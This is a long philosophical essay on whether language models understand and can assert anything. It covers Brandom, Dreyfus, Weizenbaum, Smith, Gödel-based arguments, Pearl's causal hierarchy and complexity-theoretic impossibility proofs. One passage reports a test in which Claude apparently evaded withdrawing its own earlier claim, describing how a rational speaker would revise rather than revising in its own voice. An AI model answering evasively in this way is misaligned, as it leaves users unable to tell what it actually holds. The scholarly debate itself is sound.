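Robert Brandom built a theory of sapience on this idea, chiefly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things with a child who says the same words. The parrot may be as accurate as the child, but the child also knows that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that being scarlet is a reason to call it red. The parrot makes no such connections, so Brandom concludes that only the child has the concept of red. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018)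 describes how he ranks beings in three layers. Simple performers like the parrot respond reliably to their surroundings, rational beings give and ask for reasons, and logical beings can also use words such as "if" and "not" to state which inferences they accept.

The connections depend on what else a speaker believes. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* repeats Brandom's example that "it's red" is a reason to think a raspberry is ripe but a reason to think a blackberry isn't.

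Brandom's theory also has a social half. Suppose Anna tells her colleagues that the meeting is on Tuesday. She has undertaken a commitment, and they can hold her to it and to whatever follows from it. If one of them shows her an invitation for Wednesday, she loses her entitlement to the claim unless she can explain the invitation away. Her colleagues keep track of what she is committed and entitled to, as players keep score in a game, and she does the same for them. She may have commitments she hasn't noticed. If she has also said that she never comes in on Tuesdays, the others can point out that she will miss the meeting. In *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) still includes assertion and denial in his minimal model of such a practice, as ways of expressing acceptance or rejection.

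The part of Brandom's theory about inference is close to what Hills and Kvanvig say about understanding, and language models meet it fairly well. Asked whether a scarlet thing could be green all over, a model will usually give the child's answer, with reasons. So the parrot example doesn't count against language models, despite the slogan about stochastic parrots. If the theory excludes them, it must be because of the part about commitment.

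### Whether talk can be built out of simpler abilities

Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, applied his approach to AI in a lecture that became the third chapter of his book *Between Saying and Doing*. He restated strong AI as a claim about abilities:

1. There is a set of abilities, each of which something that can't talk could have.
2. An algorithm could combine those abilities into the ability to talk.

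Long division is an example of what Brandom means by combining abilities. A pupil who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers can do long division by carrying out those operations in the right order. Brandom uses "talk" to mean discursive practice, in which people make claims and give reasons for them. He defines this version of strong AI without mentioning symbols, so Searle's argument about syntax doesn't directly apply to it.

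Brandom doubts that the ability to talk can be broken down into simpler abilities in this way. Anyone who gives reasons must revise her beliefs when she learns something new, and which beliefs need revising depends on everything else she believes. Any change in the world also alters countless relations, and she must ignore nearly all of them. Jerry Fodor illustrated this problem with the "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Brandom argues that only a creature with language can consider such elaborate properties, so only a creature with language has to ignore them. He infers that no algorithm could build the skill of ignoring them out of the abilities of creatures that can't talk.

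That inference is the weak point. Only someone doing long division can misplace a remainder, but long division still breaks down into simpler steps. Likewise, a problem that only talkers face might be solved by parts that don't talk, working together.

Brandom contrasts building an ability by algorithm with building it by training. Children learn to talk without being given an algorithm. A teacher demonstrates and corrects until the pupil can go on alone. This works because pupils happen to react to the lessons in certain ways, and a cat would not learn to count from the same lessons. Somebody writing an algorithm has to know how the new ability is made up of the old ones, but a teacher doesn't.

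Language models blur the contrast between training and algorithms. Engineers produce them by training, but a trained model runs as an algorithm whose basic steps are arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do. So if a language model really takes part in giving and asking for reasons, the ability to talk breaks down into simpler abilities, even though nobody knew how beforehand.

If it doesn't take part, the explanation is probably not that it can't tell what is relevant. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* gives an exchange in which a user asks what Paris is known for and gets an answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the next answer drops the Louvre and mentions a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. One exchange is little evidence of reliability, but it shows the kind of updating that Brandom thought an algorithm couldn't provide.

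### Whether a model can assert anything

Philosophers have used Brandom's theory to defend language models as well as to criticise them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think the theory suits these models well. Older programs typically needed a general rule that all apples are fruit before they could get from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". Sellars and Brandom hold that people make such inferences directly, and Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models do too, because they learn the inferences from how people use the words. Models can also work out what a word refers to from the text around it. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", part of BERT, an early Transformer, links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig".

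Arai and Tsugawa also find something like Brandom's social half in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The penalty for each comparison is

−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *r*₁ is the score of the answer the person preferred and *r*₂ is the score of the other. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa regard negative feedback as a sanction, like the disapproval a community uses to enforce its norms.

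The comparison is only partly convincing. Anna's colleague challenges a specific claim and gives a reason, but the formula contains only a preference between two whole answers. The penalty would be the same whether the rater disliked a false date or a rude tone. But parents often correct small children with only a frown, so crude feedback may be enough to start with.

A more serious problem is that Brandom distinguishes what people approve of from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa observe that if someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, a model would probably produce the second sentence. They conclude that truth for a language model depends on consensus. But that sentence would still be false, and a good theory should allow that a whole community can be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are sapient in Brandom's sense.

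Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses the same theory to argue that models only simulate assertion. He distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires. On his account, a model has mastered norms about which words tend to occur together, which differ from norms about what follows from what. He also rejects the milder descriptions of a model as a spokesman who asserts things on someone else's behalf, or as a toddler who has partly learned to assert. There is usually no identifiable person behind a model's content, and a toddler, unlike a model, is already somewhat sensitive to the norms of inference.

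The claim about which norms a model has mastered is doubtful, because engineers who reward a model for computer-checked proofs are rewarding valid steps, however unusual the wording. The claim that a model lacks the standing to assert anything is harder to answer. A party guest who says "I now pronounce you husband and wife" doesn't marry anybody because he isn't a registrar, not because of what he is made of or how he is organised inside. If assertion also depends on standing, neither the distinction between simulating a storm and simulating a sum nor an examination of the machine will settle whether a model can assert anything.

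Fenoglio accepts that consequence. On this view, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. Even a very capable machine could not prove by its behaviour that it occupies such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one.

This may be right about assertion, but it can't be the whole truth about sapience. Courts in many places once denied slaves the standing to testify, but slaves understood what they had seen as well as any other witness. A follower of Brandom can reply that they held one another to their claims all along and that the courts were wrong to ignore them. That is a good reply, but it relies on what those people could do, regardless of the standing others allowed them.

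### Who is committed when a model retracts a claim

If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model will typically apologise and correct itself. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, because the output adjusts to fit the norm that speakers should withdraw their mistakes. Norm-responsibility requires more, because a responsible speaker recognises a claim as her own and accepts that it binds her afterwards. Leighton denies that current models do this, partly because a model may repeat the same mistake in the next conversation. Giving the model a record of earlier conversations wouldn't be enough, since it could retrieve an old statement without treating it as something to defend or withdraw. Leighton says that having the model write out its working before it answers wouldn't be enough either.

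Forgetting a retraction doesn't show that it was never real. A man who can't form new memories might sincerely withdraw a claim and then repeat it an hour later. We would say he had asserted the claim and withdrawn it, though we wouldn't rely on him to remember. We learn more by looking at what a model does within a single conversation when new information should change several of its claims.

Muhammad tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude recommended regulation rather than a ban, partly because AI companions could provide "genuine comfort". He then asked Claude to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Finally, he stipulated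 that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread.

Muhammad objects that Claude never withdrew its claim about comfort in its own voice. Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not clearly revise its own. Chatbots are often evasive in this way, but it is hard to say what that proves. Muhammad had made up the findings, and careful people often answer conditionally when asked to suppose something. Politicians hedge in much the same way, and we don't conclude that they never assert anything. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and the standard strict.

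If the model has no commitment, perhaps its maker does. Leighton divides responsibility among the developers who train a model, the businesses that deploy it and the users who decide to rely on it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

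However, an airline may also have to pay for what a human clerk tells passengers, and the clerk still makes assertions. So Air Canada's liability doesn't prove that the chatbot asserted nothing. It does seem that nobody can at present hold a model to its word as Anna's colleagues can hold her to hers. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but this is more like repairing a machine than making a person answer for a lie.

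A company can be responsible for what its model says without understanding it. If a model explains to a student why there is no largest prime, the company may have to answer for any errors, though perhaps none of the people responsible know the proof. Answering for a claim is therefore different from understanding how it connects to other claims, even if people usually learn to do both together. A machine that can't be held responsible might still understand mathematics.

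### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s. He thought that intelligence rests on skills that nobody can fully write down as rules. A beginner at chess or driving follows rules, but an expert mostly sees what to do. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) gives the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers things like the horse's age, past results and jockey, but what matters on the day could be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list every fact that might matter, and a program that checked everything would never finish. Dreyfus thought people notice what matters without checking everything because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the situation.

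Some of his remarks about particular machines did not hold up. In 1965 he reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program written at MIT beat him. He held that good players zero in on the promising part of the board, while computers count out possibilities. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Its win showed that counting could be enough to beat the best player, but not that people play this way. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions a second. This selective search is much closer to zeroing in, and AlphaZero did it without a body.

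In 1992 Dreyfus granted that neural networks avoided some of his objections to rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. This looks wrong for ordinary conversation. GPT-5 passed the fifteen-minute Turing test, and it could hardly have done so if it could not tell what was relevant to say.

A defender of Dreyfus could say that the model's sense of relevance comes from the people who wrote its training text, and that those people have bodies. That is true, but children also get much of their sense of relevance from other people. The objection is stronger for skills that people seldom put into words, such as judging how hard to pull a stuck drawer. Even for these skills, the lack of a body may be a limitation only of present machines. Fenoglio notes that researchers who want to build AI around world models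 already include embodied learning in their programme.

### Deciding, choosing and giving a damn

People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. A computer can decide by calculation, but choosing takes judgement, which he thought came from living a human life. A program can decide that a debt is overdue, for example, but on his view only a person can choose to forgive it. John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer, and Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

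Weizenbaum also expected that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford a machine that recognised speech, which ordinary telephones now do. But his main claim was about what people ought to hand over to computers, and no technical success could refute that. His distinction is less helpful as an account of what judgement is. A model can set out the reasons for and against forgiving a debt and recommend forgiveness. It does so by calculation, but our own choices depend on chemistry, so we still need to know why calculation would stop the result from being a choice.

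In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following a conversation or a story takes common sense. For example, readers of the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" know that "it" is the raincoat, because a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a raincoat there. He thought such understanding also takes a concern for who one is and how one's life is going. Someone who had never cared about being a coward would miss much of a story about cowardice.

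Current language models handle sentences like the one about the raincoat easily, so common sense of that sort doesn't require caring. Neither does much other understanding. A mechanic who doesn't care whether an engine ever runs again may still know exactly what is wrong with it. Haugeland's claim is more plausible for shame, which may be hard to understand without experience, as love and grief are.

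The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took up Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and distinguished it from judgement, which he described as dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. Someone with judgement knows the difference between the world and her picture of it, and cares whether the picture is right. An image classifier trained on chest X-rays will typically produce a tumour score for a photograph of a cat, because nothing in it checks whether the image shows a chest. Smith expected reckoning systems to do more and more tasks, so their successes aren't evidence against his view.

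A language model that accepts images would probably point out that the picture shows a cat. This would not prove that the model cares about the truth, which depends on what caring is. A functionalist can say that caring about the truth is whatever makes a thinker check her results, notice when one can't be right and give up a convenient answer. This account doesn't require feeling. A sceptic might object that a trained model would only be pursuing its reward. We could suspect the same of a scientist who wants a prize, and we could find out by seeing what she does when accepting the truth would mean losing the prize. Researchers can test models in a similar way. Smith didn't claim that only human beings could ever have judgement, and a machine that passed such tests in unfamiliar situations would have at least much of what he asked for.

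### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) bring many of these complaints together in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that a language model has something quite different at each. Some of these contrasts can be tested, while others depend on what judgement is.

| Fault line | What people have | What models have, on this account | What would settle it |
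|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and a social setting | Text | Partly tests, partly a theory of meaning |
| Parsing | A grasp of the situation | Text cut into tokens | Tests of what happens after the cutting |
| Experience | Memories, concepts, a feel for objects and people | Statistical associations | Tests |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No aims of their own | An account of what an aim is |
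| Causality | Causal models | Correlations | Tests |
| Metacognition | Awareness of doubt, and the ability to withhold judgement | A forced answer | Tests |
| Value | Commitments and real stakes | Probable words | Partly tests, partly an account of judgement |

The paper often presents claims that need testing as if they followed from how the models are built. It describes a model's output as a random walk from token to token. That is accurate, but like "next-word prediction" it leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities, which is where any reasoning would have to take place. One could also describe a person typing a proof as moving from symbol to symbol with certain probabilities. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point out that a tokenizer might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". A fair comparison with human perception would include the model's later layers, which can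 still treat the pieces as one word.

They also state that models lack metacognition entirely and can't realise that they don't know something. This is too strong. Fenoglio, who is sceptical of machine understanding, summarises research in which models showed some ability to estimate their own knowledge and a limited, very unreliable awareness of their inner states. A model must always produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know", and it could depend on a real inner signal of doubt.

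Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence on values is more troubling. They cite a study in which models consistently answered that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing a woman to prevent one. Anyone who cared about what happened to the woman would see that torture is worse. Later training had probably made the models especially wary of the word "harass", which fits the complaint that they respond to words and not to what matters. Better training might also remove this fault.

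Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think removing such faults would be enough. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a user gets an answer without judging it, and they say this persists even when a system's answers are accurate. This is a reasonable worry about users, but it applies equally to a patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis without question, and nobody infers from that that the doctor has no judgement.

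They would reply that the doctor has something to lose if she is wrong, while a model does not. Having something to lose can make people careful, but it can also distort their judgement, which is why judges are expected to step aside when they have a personal interest in a case. We do want a judge to care about deciding correctly, which is closer to what Smith meant by caring. A functional account is more likely to explain that kind of caring than to explain the fear of losing one's job.

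## Mathematical arguments that computation or correlation cannot suffice

Some arguments against machine understanding start from theorems about formal proof, cause and effect, or the difficulty of learning from examples. People can disagree with Searle about the Chinese room, or with Brandom about assertion, without making a logical mistake, but they can't reject a theorem that way once they have checked its proof. However, none of these theorems is about minds, so each argument needs a further premise to connect its theorem to them, and nobody has proved those premises.

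### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and find a true statement about numbers that the system can't prove.

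He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could double as a statement about proofs. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. Suppose F proves G. F can check that proof by arithmetic, so F also proves that a proof of G exists.
2. But F can show that G is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists. Having proved G, it can therefore prove that claim too, and it contradicts itself.
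3. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
4. G is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. So if F is consistent, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that minds are machines, and Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A computer that prints out mathematical theorems corresponds to some formal system F, so if F is consistent, there is a sentence G that the computer can never print. A human mathematician who follows the four steps can see that G is true. She can therefore do something that this computer can't, and the same is true of any other computer. Lucas and Penrose concluded that human understanding of mathematics isn't computation. Their argument needs only one sentence that each computer can't print, so computers could prove any number of new theorems without refuting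 it.

The extra premise is that the mathematician can see that G is true. Putnam had already objected to this in 1960. Step 4 proves only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. She may well know this for a simple system, but a system that matched everything human mathematicians can prove would be enormously complicated. Even simple axioms can turn out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms he had chosen as a foundation for arithmetic were plainly true, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 and pointed out that they led to a contradiction.

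Penrose later tried to make the argument without inspecting F. Suppose a mathematician learns that her own reasoning is equivalent to F. She is certain that her methods lead only to truths, so she infers that F is consistent, and then she infers G, which F can't prove. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is her certainty about her own methods, which he argued would lead any reasoner into contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. Gödel had proved the closely related result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

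Missing one truth about yourself is also less of a handicap than it sounds. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but we wouldn't conclude that they have a mental power he lacked.

Turing had noticed another problem with this kind of argument by 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that theorems like Gödel's apply to machines that never make mistakes, and show nothing about how intelligent a machine might be if it is allowed to make some. His point applies well to language models. The arithmetic inside a model follows exact rules, but the sentences it produces can be inconsistent, just as a computer in perfect working order can print "7 + 5 = 13". Lucas's argument has to apply Gödel's theorem to the statements the machine puts forward. If those statements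 contradict one another, the theorem doesn't prevent G from being among them.

Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that he meant the statements they would accept in the end. But a machine can correct mistakes too, and nobody knows which formal system, if any, would describe the final verdicts of either. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses any machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't claim that his theorem established it.

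Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would be only that human mathematicians understand numbers by doing something other than computing. A computer could still understand numbers in its own way. For example, it might grasp why there is no largest prime even if it could never prove a particular statement about its own proofs.

### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to create the modern mathematics of causation, has a different complaint, which is about learning from data. He thinks that deep learning, the method behind language models, amounts to "just curve fitting", in a remark that Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, quotes. (Bishop thinks that adding causal reasoning wouldn't help, because in his view no computation can understand anything.)

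*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what fitting a curve to data can leave out. Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because rich countries have more of both. A country's chocolate consumption helps predict how many laureates it has, but a minister who wants more laureates won't get them by handing out chocolate.

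Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels:

- **Seeing:** what does one thing tell us about another? How many laureates should we expect in a country that eats a lot of chocolate?
- **Intervening:** what would happen if we changed something? How many laureates would there be if the government gave everyone chocolate?
- **Imagining otherwise:** what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different? Would this laureate have won her prize if she had never eaten chocolate?

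An example with two coins shows that the first level doesn't determine the second. In world A, somebody flips a fair coin, X, and a mechanism makes a second coin, Y, show the same side. In world B, somebody flips Y and the mechanism makes X match it. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

| | World A: Y copies X | World B: X copies Y |
|---|---|---|
| How often both coins show 1 | Half the time | Half the time |
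| How often both coins show 0 | Half the time | Half the time |
| How often the coins differ | Never | Never |
| Chance that Y is 1 when we *see* that X is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y is 1 when we *set* X to 1 | 1 | ½ |

An observer who only watches the coins could record a billion flips and still not know which world she is in. She can find out by setting X to 1 herself. In world A, Y will then always show 1, but in world B it will still show 1 only half the time.

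Pearl writes *do*(X = 1) for setting X to 1, to distinguish it from seeing that X is 1. To calculate the effect, we write the joint probability of all the variables as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. We then delete the factor for X, because setting X overrides its usual causes.

- In world A, *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*). Deleting *P*(*x*) leaves *P*(*y* | *x*), so *P*(Y = 1 | *do*(X = 1)) = 1.
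- In world B, *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*). Deleting *P*(*x* | *y*) leaves *P*(*y*), so *P*(Y = 1 | *do*(X = 1)) = ½.

Experiments don't settle the third level either. Suppose that in a large trial half the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial gives the same figures either way. But if Tom took the pill and got better, he would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

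Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem: even complete knowledge of the answers at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the level above. More data of the same kind won't help, but extra assumptions can. For example, if someone tells the observer that X always lands before Y, she can rule out world B.

Applying this argument to language models requires two premises. The first is that understanding the world requires answers from the higher levels. This seems right, since a mechanic needs such answers to understand an engine. The second is that a language model has learned only by seeing, which is much more open to dispute.

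### What a reader can learn about causes

Suppose someone in each coin world has done the experiment and left a note. In world A it reads "I turned X over and Y followed", and in world B it reads "I turned X over and nothing happened to Y". A visitor can then tell the worlds apart by reading the note, without touching either coin.

Zečević and colleagues describe a loophole in the theorem. A model that learns from text can only observe, but the text it observes includes reports of experiments and explanations of how things work. Their example is that the air gets colder as you go up a mountain. With suitable assumptions, a scientist could work out which causes which from measurements of altitude and temperature, but a reader can learn it from an encyclopedia article. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't rule out learning about causes from text. The reader has to rely on the writer being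 right, though, and a lot of text about causes is wrong.

People get most of their causal knowledge this way too. Few of us have run an experiment on whether smoking causes cancer. Astronomers can't intervene on stars, but they understand a good deal about why stars shine, partly because other scientists have done experiments on gases and atomic nuclei.

Some models can also intervene, as the observer did when she turned X over. A model with access to a computer can change one line of a program, run it again and read the result. Software also makes questions at the third level convenient to answer. Running a program twice on the same input, with and without the changed line, shows what would have happened otherwise in that particular case. But this gives the model experience of programs, not of pills, and it may still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

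### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues found the loophole, but they don't think models understand causes. They propose that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer appeared in its training data and repeating it suited the training objective. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", which recites other people's causal findings but can't make its own. They admit that confirming this would be extremely difficult, because it would require tracing the causal facts in the training text.

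They tested four models on 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, and two other models got 50 and 20 per cent. The newer GPT-4 answered every question correctly, but it may have seen them in training, since an earlier version of the study was already online. GPT-3 also got every question right when the researchers first showed it some worked examples. Such an improvement can be misleading, because a model could score 75 per cent on this test by always answering yes, and two of the models did tend to give the same answer every time.

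A smaller but more revealing test used questions about chains of causes involving imaginary things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, while GPT-4 got all six. Nobody had ever written that Quabs cause Wahrgs, so GPT-4 couldn't have been reciting that fact. It could have been reciting the general pattern, which is common in text, but applying a pattern to a new case is more than parroting, and it is a fair part of what Hills means by cognitive control. Six easy questions can't establish much, and these models are now several years old, so the study is better evidence about what causal parroting would look like than about whether current models do it.

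Zečević and colleagues also suggest that understanding means learning from physical measurements, and that reading the article lacks this component. That can't be right as it stands, because astronomers would then understand very little. In Hills's charity example, the man's problem is that he can't tell when the reason stops applying, not that he heard it from his friend. A model with the same problem would correctly answer that air gets colder with altitude, but would go wrong when asked about a heated cabin on top of a mountain.

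### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of a situation if it still makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to that situation. The agent sees only part of the situation before it decides. People tell it what they have changed but don't let it retrain. The result is relevant to both sides of this dispute.

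Suppose an agent bets on the coins by guessing Y. It earns 1 for correctly guessing 1 and 1.5 for correctly guessing 0. Somebody sets X to 1 and tells the agent. In world A it should guess 1, since Y is certain to be 1. In world B it should guess 0, which earns 0.75 on average, against 0.5 for guessing 1. An agent that chooses well in whichever world it is in must therefore have learned something that distinguishes the two worlds, which it could not have learned by watching the coins.

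The agent's choices also reveal the probabilities. Suppose that in world B somebody sets X to 1 and, with probability *p*, also forces Y to be 1. The chance that Y is 1 is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. The agent should switch its guess from 0 to 1 when that chance reaches 0.6, at *p* = 0.2, because both guesses then earn the same on average (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5). An observer who sees the agent switch at *p* = 0.2 can calculate that Y is 1 half the time when nobody forces it. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to reconstruct the whole network of causes that affect what the agent earns.

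The result holds for almost all decision problems of this type, except finely balanced ones where a cause makes no difference to the best choice. If the agent's earnings fall slightly short of the best possible, the outsider still recovers a causal model, but it is slightly inaccurate and may leave out some weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can work out how to do well after such changes.

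They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't try things at random, so to keep making good decisions she needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. Any machine that did her job equally well would need to know this too.

The original proof covers only decisions that don't change the situation, such as predictions and diagnoses. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* lists a later paper that extends the proof to agents whose actions change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related claim about agents with more general abilities.

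This theorem undermines the idea that a machine could cope with every change by correlation alone. But it is also conditional, and it doesn't show that any language model is robust enough to meet the condition. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. Pearl's followers could use this to argue that causal knowledge is indispensable, and that a model without it will eventually fail in an unfamiliar situation.

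Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned a causal model" in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one, so an outsider could extract the model from them. They don't show that the agent decides by using an inner structure that mirrors the causes. A version of Block's table that stored the best choice for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of learning a causal model. Someone with an ability-based view could accept that as it stands, but someone with a model-based view would still need to look inside the agent.

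### Whether learning to be human-like is too hard

The causal argument is about what data can reveal, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that even ideal data would not be enough. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Their objection is that an engineer would take too long to find it.

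Their engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, with no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning that anybody will ever invent. She also needs very little success. For each situation *s* there is a set *B*ₛ of things a person might do, out of a larger set *B* of possible behaviours. Her program A only has to satisfy

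Pr[A(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks at random. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, the fraction is 5 per cent. The term ε(*n*) is a small margin above that, where *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find a program that beats chance by this margin every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

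The theorem is that no efficient method can do this. A method is efficient, in the technical sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million but 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps is practical only for small problems.

The proof relies on an artificial puzzle in which someone supplies examples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either some small, fast program predicts the 0s and 1s perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

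1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, as if the inputs were situations and the 0s and 1s were human behaviour.
3. Run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If the best one clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, it almost certainly doesn't.
5. The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

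Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will differ from people in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to substantial parts of human thought, such as language and reasoning.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap at step 2. Dr. Ingenia wanted a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives the method examples from an arbitrary puzzle. Nobody has shown that a method that works on human behaviour would also work on the puzzle. Human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players make legal moves, for instance), whereas the puzzle's 0s and 1s might come from something like a code designed to be unbreakable.

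Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by putting other tasks into the same proof. If we replace human behaviour with labels for whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, the mathematics doesn't change, and we seem to have proved that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A computer can do that easily, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no efficient method learns *everything* learnable, a kind of result that computer scientists have known for decades.

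Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that these conditions make her task easier in some ways but may make it harder in another, because they require her method to work on any data whatsoever.

Someone might try to repair the proof by saying that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that the data might then include the intermediate steps, which could make learning much easier, and that people mostly carry out procedures somebody has already written down. Nobody could predict encrypted output if the secret key were hidden, but that has little bearing on whether a machine could learn to think. He claims only that this proof doesn't rule out human-like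 AI, not that such AI is possible.

Language models also pose a problem for the theorem's wider conclusions. If the possible behaviours are strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them are gibberish, so the random success rate is practically zero. A model that usually answers in sensible sentences easily beats that rate. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that these situations are fairly simple, and that models will fail badly as situations become more complex. That may happen, but experiments would need to test it.

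Another difficulty for the proof is that children learn to behave like human beings in a few years, from much less data than Dr. Ingenia has. Presumably evolution has given them brains that are good at this kind of learning. Engineers may never find an equally good starting point for a machine, but the proof doesn't show that they can't.

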